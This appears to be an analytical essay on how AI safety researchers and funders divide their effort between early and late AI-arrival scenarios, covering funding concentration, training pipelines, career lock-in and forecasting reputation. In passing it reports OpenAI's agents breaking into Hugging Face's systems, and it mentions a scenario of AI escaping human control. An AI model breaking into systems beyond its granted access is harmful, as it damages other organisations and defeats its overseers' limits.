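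Some researchers have moved in the opposite direction. In November 2026, Goodfire, an interpretability company, published two pieces arguing that neural networks are much easier to understand than most people had thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) revisited an early image model whose last layer had seemed to consist almost entirely of neurons with several unrelated functions. In later models with ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) found that people could briefly describe neurons in language models and predict when they would fire.

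Cammarata thinks that much of the field, himself included, misread a few famous examples, such as a neuron that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded from these examples that networks combine unrelated concepts, so they built sparse autoencoders to separate them. If he is right, those misreadings misdirected years of work by many teams. His essay is a working hypothesis, but The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The ambitious project has lost two leading teams, but it still has researchers and may soon have more money.

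### Different methods with the same weakness

A field can also use many methods and still be concentrated, if one problem would defeat them all. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this possibility for seven alignment techniques. It starts from defence in depth, the engineering practice of using several protections so that one can fail without causing a disaster. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If they always fail under the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, which is no safer than having only one.

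Real protections probably fall between the two. Suppose half of each protection's failures come from one condition that defeats all ten, such as a sudden jump in AI abilities, and the other failures are independent. The chance of total failure is then about 5%, and adding ten more protections with the same weakness would leave it at about 5%. Adding a single protection that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons would cut it to about 1.5%.

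Dung and Mai compared their seven techniques against seven general ways to fail. These include a sudden jump in AI abilities, and safety measures that are so expensive or reduce performance so much that developers decide not to use them. Dung and Mai tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable differences, and recommended prioritizing techniques that fail under different conditions from the others. Their conclusion rests on reasoning about how each technique might fail, not on measured failure rates.

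Five of the seven techniques belong to the human feedback group, which was already the largest in Delaney and colleagues' count. Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety tests and governance, so the field as a whole is more varied than their sample. But some of those protections could share weaknesses too. For example, emergency plans, monitoring tools and a new law might all fail if AI advanced from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few weeks.

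### A field that reads its own work

People who share training, funders and reading may also overlook the same problems. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how the field built a "parallel universe" in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving it. Publishing this way lets them keep up with new models, since academic papers take a long time to write. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects artificial general intelligence to take off within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing.

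Researchers who expect AI soon skip the slow process of academic review, so they hear less from outsiders who might have questioned their timelines. This may protect short timelines from criticism. But the separation from outsiders isn't complete. Nanda and colleagues credit both academics and the safety community with helping them reach their conclusions, and much of the criticism of short timelines comes from inside the field, including from Ord.

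Self-publishing also makes the field harder to measure. Delaney and colleagues counted only papers, so their method would have missed both posts in which the interpretability teams announced their new priorities.

### How far each kind of evidence goes

| Evidence | Date | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's remark and Dickens's reply | 2026 | Well-informed people disagree about which way the field leans | Which of them is right |
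| Posts by team at Anthropic | December 2026 | Which teams publish often | How many people work in each team, or for which date |
| Staff estimates in the Shallow Review | December 2025 | The rough size of two interpretability groups | Their size now, or which dates they plan for |
| Papers counted by Delaney and colleagues | 2022 to 2024 | Which methods three companies published on | Unpublished work, later changes, or dates |
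| Statements by two interpretability teams | 2025 and 2026 | Why those teams now prefer work that pays off sooner | Whether the rest of the field has followed |
| Analysis by Dung and Mai | 2025 | How different techniques could fail together | How likely that is |
| Reporting by Transformer | Undated | How the field could come to share a mistake | Whether it has done so |

None of this evidence shows what share of people work on each scenario, but even a rough survey could. In the field of 400 researchers, where the best number for the early scenario was 300, having 320 people there (80% of the field) wasted almost none of the field's strength, while having 380 (95%) wasted a fifth of it. A random sample of 100 researchers would usually be enough to distinguish these cases, since the margin of error would be about eight percentage points in the first and four in the second.

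In a survey of researchers, choosing the question would be harder than finding the sample. Many researchers would say their work helps whenever transformative AI arrives, and some would be right. It might be more revealing to ask whether they would still choose the same project if they knew AI would not transform the world before 2040.

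## Do funders correct the crowding or add to it?

A large funder could ask every applicant that question and act on the answers. Researchers usually can't see which scenarios others have chosen, but a big grantmaker reads hundreds of proposals a year and decides how much to spend on each kind of work. If 380 of the 400 researchers were preparing for early AI, a funder that paid most of their salaries could restore the best division, 300 early and 100 late, by offering 80 good jobs on the late scenario.

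The largest funder has long followed a rule that would lead it to correct the crowding, if its estimates were right. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger explains that the organisation has tried to make each additional dollar do about the same amount of good wherever it goes, by moving money towards the better area until it does. Researchers are likewise divided well among scenarios when one more researcher would do about the same amount of good in any of them.

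However, the rule depends on the funder's beliefs about each scenario, and a mistaken belief affects every grant. If a funder that pays for the whole field thinks one of two equally important scenarios is three times as important as the other, the field loses the equivalent of 54 researchers, just as it would if a cascade had spread the same belief. If ten equal funders independently make mistakes of that size, each equally likely to favour either scenario, their mistakes mostly cancel out and the average loss is only about five researchers, but ten funders who rely on the same forecast would do no better than one.

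### How applicants learn what to propose

Applicants can also amplify a funder's beliefs by adapting their plans to them. In early 2025, the organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, published *A Call for AI Safety Research*, a detailed request for work on several technical safety problems. It began by noting that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, and it stressed the risk that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them. Researchers who wanted a grant therefore had a reason to present their work as a response to that risk, on roughly that schedule. Berger credits the call with helping to raise the organisation's technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

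Berger warns of a "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats the groups it supports almost like subcontractors. Funding whatever clears a fixed standard helps avoid this, because applicants often know more about their own problem than the funder. But he also wants his staff to take responsibility for whole problems and help create organisations that don't yet exist.

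Funders could correct crowding by creating organisations, because they can't support work on the late scenario if nobody proposes any. A grantmaker writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that their team identifies a gap, recruits a founder and helps the new project start quickly. The team used this method more as its timelines shortened, because it had received no good applications for many important gaps. Grantmakers who expect AI soon will probably notice mostly the gaps that matter soon, so the method may fill gaps in the early scenario without adding work on the late one.

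### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving accounts for a little over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. In a summer 2026 edition of its bulletin, Manifund estimated that the funders it covered would give about $1.8 billion that year, including $1 billion (56%) from Coefficient Giving. These are rough estimates, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Manifund put Longview's total at $350 million by doubling its first-half spending, while another edition put it at $200 million. Coefficient Giving's share is almost the same in both editions.

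In 2025 Coefficient Giving's share was a little under three-quarters. The other funders' total has since grown more than fivefold, so the money is now about as concentrated as if it came from two or three equal funders, compared with fewer than two the year before. But there are fewer independent opinions than funders. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, got its initial money partly from Dustin Moskovitz, who is also one of Coefficient Giving's main donors, and partly from Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

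A smaller funder can still make a difference by supporting what the largest one won't. An older forum post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, lists gaps left by Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. Some think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Foundations couldn't contribute to political campaigns. Open Philanthropy had judged most work on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason) not good enough to fund. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety that year.

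The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, can also change its plans quickly. In March 2026, Berger wrote that its spending on AI might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might do more good by starting organisations that could grow later. By September, that spending was on track to nearly triple. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, and gave $160 million to one new alignment organisation, Resolution. The head of its AI and biosecurity work said the increase was mainly because transformative AI seemed likely to come sooner and because organisations needed time to grow before a possible wave of new donations.

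The same executive thought most of Coefficient Giving's work was worth doing even if AI came late, and in March Berger described its approach as diversified, so it has not necessarily bet everything on early AI. But he also wrote that, after years of half expecting AI progress to slow down, he now saw continued fast progress as the default. He added in a footnote that this kind of extrapolation, which is how momentum investors crowd into a share, can drive bubbles.

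### What Project Tailwind left out

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving also invited people to found new AI safety organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and with finance, which has independent auditors. Coefficient Giving wanted founders to build similar institutions for AI, and it offered a bounty to people who referred successful candidates.

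Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three sizes of grant. Founders could get $200,000 to $2 million to test an idea over 9 to 18 months, or $2 million to $20 million to build an organisation over 18 to 36 months. The largest grants could exceed $200 million. Founders could apply for more money as soon as their work was going well.

The policy was to automatically reject any proposal not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI. This would probably exclude a project on mass unemployment or the welfare of AI systems, unless its founder could connect it to a catastrophe. It would still allow work on the late scenario, such as an institute to prepare for AI in 2040, although its founder would have to renew even a three-year grant several times before then. An accident investigator for AI would be useful no matter when advanced AI arrived.

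Coefficient Giving also published a list of projects it wanted to fund, each endorsed by one of its grantmakers. Its *Build something important* explains that other people might already be working on a listed project, and that founders could propose something else. The list usefully shows founders what a grantmaker wants more of, but not how many others are about to start the same project. If thirty founders respond to one idea, the grantmakers can choose among all thirty proposals, but each founder will have worked on hers for weeks before she sees any of the others.

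### The money from AI companies

A much larger sum may soon become available. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said American philanthropy might gain about $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. He said this would equal four or five Gates Foundations, though it would be less than 10% of all American giving. The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, in which the two listings create $370 billion in new charitable assets and donors spend 10% of them each year.

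Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values at $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic also plans to place 5% of its shares in a public benefit fund, which would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Pollard gives. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in October. Manifund expected the foundation to spend $250 million on AI safety in 2026, only about 0.2% of the stake's value.

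Donors intend only part of this money for AI safety. Anthropic has mentioned AI's effects on jobs as a possible use of its 5% fund, and plans to keep doing much of its safety research inside the company. Charities for global health, poor households and animals also hope to benefit. Coefficient Giving has promised some of its future gains to malaria nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). Even a small share would change AI safety, though. If donors gave the field 5% of the $40 billion, it would receive $2 billion a year, more than Manifund expected it to receive from all funders in 2026.

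Much of the money will not arrive immediately. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Pledges can also take decades to become grants. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to act with more urgency.

### What happens if AI stalls

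This wealth depends on the success of AI companies, so it will probably be largest if AI advances quickly and smallest if progress stalls. Work on the late scenario may therefore run short of money just as people discover that they need it done. If Anthropic's founders spent 10% of their pledged wealth each year and gave a tenth of that to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion a year at the offering price. An 80% fall in the share price would cut that to about $220 million.

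Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked a few people familiar with the field how likely such a fall was within two years. One said that Claude had put the chance at 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash would affect most of the large funders at once, even if they disagree about which work to support.

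*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) raises a related concern about independence. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood relies heavily on funding from Coefficient Giving, which expects new donors whose wealth comes from AI companies. Those donors might be reluctant to fund work that would slow the companies down. If Chen is right about Tallinn's investments, Tallinn is a counterexample, because he funds efforts to restrict AI.

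One of the people Chen consulted thought the link between AI wealth and AI progress might be harmless, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI stalled. Donors would then have more money when the danger was nearer. A donor who expects AI to be most dangerous if it arrives quickly might even buy AI shares to have more to spend in that case.

How far to take this depends on how much more important the early scenario is, counting both its probability and the good that money could do there. Suppose a fund has $10 billion, AI shares will double if AI comes early and fall by 80% if it comes late, and other assets will keep their value. If returns to spending are logarithmic, the best choices are:

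| Importance of the early scenario compared with the late one | Share of the fund to keep in AI shares | Money available if AI comes early | Money available if AI comes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 12.5% | $11.3 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Three times as great | 69% | $16.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Eight times as great | 100% | $20.0 billion | $2.0 billion |

A donor who thinks the early scenario matters three times as much should therefore keep most of the fund in AI shares but move almost a third elsewhere. Keeping everything in AI shares would cost this donor the equivalent of about $0.9 billion. If the scenarios were equally important, doing so would cost the equivalent of $3.7 billion, more than a third of the fund.

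These figures assume a single fund. AI safety draws on the total available from all donors, so each should consider what the others own. Suppose there are ten equal funds and nine keep everything in AI shares. Even if the early scenario is three times as important as the late one, the tenth fund should own no AI shares, because the other nine have already provided far more for early AI than for late AI. Ten donors who each followed the table independently would choose the right total, but ten founders and early investors who kept their existing shares would not.

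This money may also do less good in the early scenario than assumed in the table. An employee who can't sell shares until spring 2027 could donate only months before Forethought's 2027 scenario ends, and Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to turn money into work. Forethought advises funders to lean towards 2035 partly because of this problem. But if AI stalls before then, the shares may lose much of their value. Selling some as soon as the restrictions end would protect against that, whether the donor spends the proceeds at once or saves them.

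Diversifying is difficult because a slowdown in AI could damage the rest of the economy. Anthropic employees who spoke to one of Chen's contacts expected that. A donor who replaced AI shares with a fund that tracks the whole stock market might still lose heavily in the slow scenario, so at least some of the money should be in cash or government bonds. Berger notes that safety researchers at the big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year, and if those salaries fell with share prices in a crash, funders could hire more people with each remaining dollar.

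## What happens to people trained for a scenario that does not come?

A donor who has bet too heavily on AI shares can sell them in an afternoon, but someone who has spent three years learning to test language models can't swap that for three years' experience of diplomacy with China. Lock-in is the difficulty of moving skills, careers or organisations from the scenario they were built for to another. Because moving is hard, a field's people can stay badly divided between scenarios long after everyone agrees that they are.

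### How training passes a scenario on

One common way into the field is MATS, a nonprofit training programme that now runs three fellowships a year. The autumn 2026 fellowship lasted 10 weeks, and MATS says the next will run for 12 weeks from 19 January 2027, mainly in Berkeley and London. Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, which about 80% of recent applicants received, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Other programmes are shorter. MIRI planned an eight-week fellowship on technical governance for early 2026, paying $1,200 a week.

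Applicants to MATS choose among seven tracks, including empirical research, theory, policy and biosecurity. They first take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those on the empirical track may then take a coding assessment of 3 to 5 hours and an assessment of their research taste. Finally, mentors from organizations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research rank the applicants they want. Fellows join the research agenda of a mentor or small group of mentors.

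None of these tests depends on when an applicant expects advanced AI, but the process may still favour the early scenario. A fellow with 12 weeks can finish an experiment on an existing model more easily than a theory that needs five years. A coding test selects people who are good at such experiments, and mentors who study today's models will probably want fellows who want to do the same. MATS does also train theorists and encourage applications from people who know about US-China relations, but the number of fellows in each track matters more than the number of tracks.

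Some graduates go on to train the next group. According to MATS, about 10% of its alumni have co-founded organisations, and one of these, Apollo Research, also supplied mentors for the summer 2026 fellowship. Suppose a field has 380 people working on the early scenario and 20 on the late one, and 38 of its 40 mentors work on the early one. If each mentor trains three people a year who stay with the mentor's scenario, after a year the field has 494 people on the early scenario and 26 on the late one. The early scenario's share is still 95%, and it would stay there even if nobody still believed that 95% was right.

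Training can also undo the imbalance fairly quickly. If half of the 120 newcomers each year prepared for the late scenario instead, more than a quarter of the field would be working on it within three years, without any of the original 380 having to switch.

### What it costs to change direction

*The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, found that the further scientists moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had and the less likely they were to get it published. It judged how far they had moved by the journals the new work cited. The penalty probably arises because their expertise, reputation and professional contacts were in the field they left.

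The pivot penalty may be smaller than it looks. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer wrote that the working paper had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the result. If work in a new area takes longer to gain recognition, for example, counting citations too early would understate its impact.

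People who change field at the start of a career lose less. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) studied all 171,347 doctoral applications to a large American university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to enter a different field from their last degree. After allowing for grades, test scores and other differences, the average change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%, about as much as a 0.06-point drop in undergraduate grade average.

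The students who changed field and got in were slower to finish. At any given time they were 10.7% less likely to graduate than similar students who had stayed in their field. Their publications and citations were about the same, so bringing in outside ideas had no obvious benefit or harm. The data come from one university, and many of the moves were modest, such as from physics to astronomy. A larger move, such as from machine learning to Chinese politics, would probably set a student back more.

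Funders can pay established scientists to change topic, but not cheaply. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how biomedical researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular topics. Their decision to apply depended far more on how closely the topic resembled their existing work than on the size of the grant. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times as much effect on that decision as being at the 80th percentile.

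An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that getting scientists to change direction slightly took a fourfold increase in funding, or an extra $1 million a year per scientist. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, illustrates how small such a change can be with a vaccine researcher who keeps the same laboratory animal and methods but switches to a different virus.

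AI safety's funders could still afford that price. Moving 80 people from the early scenario to the late one would cost an extra $80 million a year, about 4% of what Manifund expected the field to receive in 2026. The cost could be lower, because few AI safety researchers have lab animals and equipment to replace, and many would move for less if they thought it would do more good. It could also be higher, because switching scenarios is often a bigger step than switching from one virus to another. Myers also found that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost, because the scientists who pursue them are more productive.

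Newcomers are much cheaper to direct. A winter fellow at MATS receives a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, so $1 million would cover both for 23 people, though not their housing or their mentors' time. A funder who wants more work on the late scenario should therefore look first to people who haven't specialised yet, although someone will have to teach them.

### What would still be useful in 2035?

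Greenblatt claims that work done to prepare for early AI will be more useful if AI arrives late than work done for a late arrival would be if AI arrives early. The claim doesn't address whether the researchers themselves will still be useful. A good test for deception might still be in use in 2035 even if the person who wrote it has nothing left to contribute by then.

Engineers' skills would probably keep most of their value. Someone who can design an experiment, run it on thousands of processors and notice when the result is too good to be true can do that with almost any kind of AI. The danger for engineers is that AI systems learn to do their work. These systems are already better at writing code than at deciding which ideas to pursue, so good judgement protects an engineer more than coding speed does.

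Detailed knowledge of one model design becomes obsolete much more easily. A researcher may know which internal patterns show that a particular language model is treating a prompt as a likely test. If developers have abandoned that design by 2035, most of what she knows will be of only historical interest. She will still know how to look for such patterns, and perhaps which mistakes to avoid, but a newcomer who has read her papers will know this too.

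Political contacts may go out of date even sooner. As Ord points out in *Broad timelines*, 2035 falls in the presidential term after next, and the leading AI companies may have changed too, perhaps because a financial bubble burst. By then, American limits on chip exports might have helped China get ahead by pushing it to build its own industry. A lobbyist who has spent three years getting to know the present administration would still know how to draft a bill, and some of the civil servants she knew would remain, but most of the political appointees would have left.

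Slow theoretical work fits Greenblatt's claim best. If a theory needs until 2035 and AI arrives in 2027, the theorist won't have time to finish it. Somebody who wrongly prepared for 2027 still has years to learn something else. But a person who retrains in 2030 to work with Chinese officials will have five years of experience by 2035, instead of the eight she would have had if she had started in 2027, and the research on pivots suggests that she will be less good at the new work for a while.

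So Greenblatt seems right about theory and mostly right about engineering. But if the field is made up largely of people who know one kind of model and one administration, much less of their knowledge would carry over than he expects.

### If 2027 passes quietly

A field can also lose its reputation, which is hard to rebuild by retraining. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI progress escapes human control, with a second ending in which people slow it down. They called it their best guess at what the impact of superhuman AI might look like. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

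Most people who heard about the scenario never saw that note. Ord expects some of them to write off its authors, and perhaps everyone in AI safety, if 2027 passes without incident. He observes that academics may mean a named year as a median, but most people take it as the point when they can start complaining. The complaints began before 2027. When Kokotajlo moved his forecast for automated coding to a later date, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

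The date has since become more plausible again. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. Most of the events it described were on schedule, but measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the best score on one programming benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the prediction. By July 2026, a preliminary update had raised the estimate of the overall pace to about 75%. Then in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that AI was speeding up its own development by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

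They now expect an automated researcher in 2027, but they are less sure about AI that can do all white-collar work, which they give a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If only the automated researcher arrives, the public might not notice, because it would first appear inside a company. People could then decide that the forecast had failed even though its most important part had come true.

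If a forecaster gave the scenario a 60% chance of happening in 2027 and it does not happen that year, people should trust the forecaster somewhat less, but the forecast would be far from refuted. Newspapers will probably report it as simply wrong.

This weakens the claim that preparing for early AI does little harm if AI comes late. Safety researchers would have lost the public's trust when they needed it most, with dangerous AI still coming and officials remembering the last warning. Ord therefore advises people to avoid statements that would discredit them if AI took a long time. Taken too far, that advice would stop someone with good evidence of danger in 2027 from saying so. People could give the warning with less risk to their reputation by stating a probability along with the year and, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did, publishing the results afterwards.

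### Choices that are hard to undo

Individuals can also make decisions based on a predicted date that are difficult to reverse. Leaving a degree need not be final, because many universities let students take a leave of absence and return. But a student who resigns may have to reapply and compete with people who never left.

Spending savings is harder to reverse. Suppose a 25-year-old spends $30,000 because she expects money to mean little after AI transforms the economy. If she had invested it at 5% a year above inflation, it would have been worth about $210,000 when she was 65. Long before then, it would also have paid for several months of retraining if AI came late, or let her take a badly paid job on a neglected scenario.

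People in AI safety disagree most about doctorates. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that newcomers undervalue them. He thinks the alternatives are usually much worse at training people to lead research, but that most roles don't require that skill and a future engineer would do better to join a good team right away. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* is by someone who started a doctorate and left. One complaint was that they kept thinking of experiments but dropped them because there didn't seem to be enough computing power.

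A doctorate is much easier to leave than to enter. A student who has a place can leave it in a week, while someone who skipped a doctorate can still apply later, but only on the universities' fixed calendar. As *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* explains, someone who misses one autumn's applications has to wait another year to start. It adds that many people finish a programme like MATS with no firm plan and then face a very competitive job market.

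### A fellowship or a doctorate?

A hypothetical 22-year-old wants to reduce the risks from AI and could begin either a six-month fellowship or a five-year doctorate in January 2027. In this example, nothing she does will matter once transformative AI has arrived. If it comes within five years, it comes after two and a half, and otherwise it comes after fifteen.

Suppose a year of full-time work after the fellowship is worth 1 unit and a year of a doctoral student's research is worth 0.3. With the fellowship, she produces 2 units if AI comes early and 14.5 if it comes late. With the doctorate, she produces 0.75 units if AI comes early. If it comes late, she produces 1.5 units during the degree and 10m units in the ten years afterwards, where m is how many times as effective the doctorate makes her.

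Let p be the chance that AI comes within five years, and L how much more a unit of work is worth if it does. The doctorate is the better choice when m is greater than:

1.3 + 0.125 × L × p/(1 − p)

| Value of a unit of work in the early case compared with the late one | m needed if p is 20% | m needed if p is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| Three times as great | 1.39 | 1.86 |
| Ten times as great | 1.61 | 3.18 |

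Ord estimated 20%, and anyone who accepts the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues would presumably say 60% or more. *Timelines to what?* uses a factor of three for the extra leverage. A factor of ten is about right if returns are logarithmic and the field grows by 20% a year, because the field would then have done about ten times as much work by the late date as by the early one.

If a doctorate would make her twice as effective, she should do it at a probability of 20%, whichever row she believes. At 60%, she should still do it in the first two rows but not in the last. If it would make her only 20% more effective, she should take the fellowship in every case. Tripling the probability therefore changes the answer for some people but not others, and she may learn more by asking former doctoral students what they gained than by reading another forecast. But at 90%, with early work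 worth three times as much, the doctorate would have to make her 4.7 times as effective, which few doctorates do.

The result also depends on how late AI comes. If it came after ten years instead of fifteen, the figures in the middle row would rise to 1.8 and 2.7, because she would have only five years to use her doctorate. The middle-row figures would fall if the fellowship might not lead to a job. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. If she had a 75% chance of finding work in the field after the fellowship, and was sure of finding it with a doctorate, the figures would be about 1.0 and 1.3. That is too generous to the doctorate, since some students never finish and some graduates can't find a job.

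She may not have to choose yet. If she applies for doctorates this winter, she would normally start in autumn 2027, which leaves time for a fellowship first. A mentor there could also help her get a doctoral place. Xiang and colleagues found signs that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field removes about three-quarters of the penalty for changing field, although the result was not statistically significant on their main measure. By the autumn she would know how much she liked the work and what had happened in the first eight months of 2027. She could then start the doctorate, preferably on a topic that doesn't depend on one model design, and leave if the evidence for an early arrival became strong enough.

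## How could the field divide its effort better?

A 22-year-old choosing between a fellowship and a doctorate can estimate what each would do for her own work. Her usefulness also depends on what others her age are about to choose, which she can't easily find out. Some proposals for dividing the field's effort better would give her that information, and others would help her choose well without it.

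### Count people by scenario

The field could fairly easily produce the count of effort by timeline that Delaney calls for. Once or twice a year, somebody could ask everyone in the field which problem they work on and which arrival date the work is for, then publish the totals. If 1,100 people each spent fifteen minutes on the survey, it would take about 275 hours of their time, plus perhaps a few months of an analyst's time.

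Readers would need something to compare the totals with, such as the leverage-weighted figures in *Timelines to what?*, which would put 44% of the field's effort on the years before 2029. The author isn't sure that the present division is far from the recommended one. But 44% may be too high a target, because it partly reflects a shortage of people, which newcomers are reducing.

A reader of Delaney's post suggested a grid with kinds of work as rows, AI arrival dates as columns, and a rating of high, medium or low leverage in each cell. Delaney's examples would fill some of the cells. Policy work inside AI companies can matter even if AI arrives very soon, American government policy matters at almost any date, and Chinese domestic policy matters more if AI arrives later. Adding the number of people working on each cell would show where leverage is high and hardly anyone is working.

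The count could also lead too many readers to move to the late scenario at once. A public register of planned moves would help, because people could see when enough others had signed up. Organisations might also relabel their work if they thought a funder wanted more work on the late scenario, so an independent group should run the survey and give funders only the totals.

### Choose a rule for everyone in the same position

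Suppose a hundred newcomers with similar skills are about to enter the field, and 25 of them should work on the late scenario. If each asks where one more person would do the most good, all hundred will get the same answer. Each could instead ask which rule she would want all hundred to follow. One such rule is to toss two coins and choose the late scenario only if both land heads.

Each newcomer then goes to the late scenario with a probability of 0.25. On average 25 of the hundred do, with a standard deviation of about 4, so 95% of the time the number will be between 17 and 33. If the hundred were the whole field and returns were logarithmic, this random variation would reduce total returns by about as much as losing half a researcher.

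The rule needs no organiser, but people have to agree on the 25% and trust one another. If half of them ignore it and choose the early scenario, only about 12 people will work on the late one. The other half could make up for this by each tossing a single coin, provided they knew how many were ignoring the rule.

Tossing coins also ignores talent and interest, and someone assigned a subject she dislikes may do it badly or leave. It would be better if people with a clear reason to prefer one scenario worked on it and the rest tossed coins with adjusted odds. A training programme could do better still by offering exactly 25 places on the late scenario and choosing the applicants who suit them best. This would require little beyond finding suitable mentors, who may be scarce.

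Alternatively, all hundred people could spend a quarter of their time on the late scenario. The total effort would be right, but few people can learn a subject like Chinese politics part-time.

### Specialise by position

Delaney suggests that people should plan for different timelines depending on their job or career stage, even if they agree completely about when AI is likely to arrive. Staff at the leading AI companies and people in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, while high-school students should concentrate on longer ones because a 17-year-old will probably have little influence before the 2030s.

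This proposal is the easiest to carry out, since people already know their own positions. Career advisers could apply it immediately, and *Broad timelines* lists them, along with funders and movement builders, among those who should think about the shape of the whole portfolio. It also suits the way individuals plan, because one person can hardly prepare for 2027, 2035 and 2045 at once, while a field can divide those dates among its members.

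But the jobs people hold won't necessarily match the work that needs doing. If 350 of 400 people hold jobs suited to the early scenario, specialising by position will leave all 350 there, even if 300 would be best. An adviser would still need to know how many people work on each scenario to decide whether to steer the next student towards an AI company or away from one.

Students may also leave the late scenario as their careers progress. Someone who starts preparing for 2045 at 17 may join an AI company at 23 and switch to working on the next model's release, which would then be in line with the same advice. If most students do this, the late scenario will always have plenty of beginners but hardly any experts. Keeping some of them would require funding senior jobs on the late scenario.

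### Reserve money for different views

A large funder could set money aside for scenarios it thinks less important. The model for this is worldview diversification, the practice of dividing money among several sets of beliefs about how to do good. *Worldview diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains why Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, did this instead of spending everything on its best guess.

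Much of the argument depends on diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that in causes such as AI risk, giving ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. He then imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If spending a tenth of the money on one of the other nine does 1 unit of good, putting everything into the favourite does 10 units and an equal split does 14. The best division gives the favourite a little over half the money and does almost 16.

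Karnofsky limited the argument to worldviews of roughly similar value, because diminishing returns can't make up for a cause being thousands of times worse. He also thought the practice made no sense for someone giving $100,000 a year. Such a donor can't push any large cause far into diminishing returns, so she may as well give everything to the most useful one.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes the four worldviews that now guide its grants. They concern global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. Almost all AI safety work falls under catastrophic risks. The policy therefore protects funding for animals from being diverted to early AI, but doesn't protect funding for late AI. The organisation would have to reserve part of its AI budget to do that.

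Coefficient Giving's main reason for diversifying is that people who disagree about the moral importance of animals may have no common scale for comparing their causes. People who disagree about whether AI will arrive in 2028 or 2045 usually do have one, since they want the same outcome and will eventually find out who was right. The case for reserving shares of funding for different arrival dates therefore has to rest on diminishing returns and on keeping options open. A funder that already employs someone who knows China's AI researchers, for example, could expand that work quickly in 2029, while other funders would first have to learn who those researchers are.

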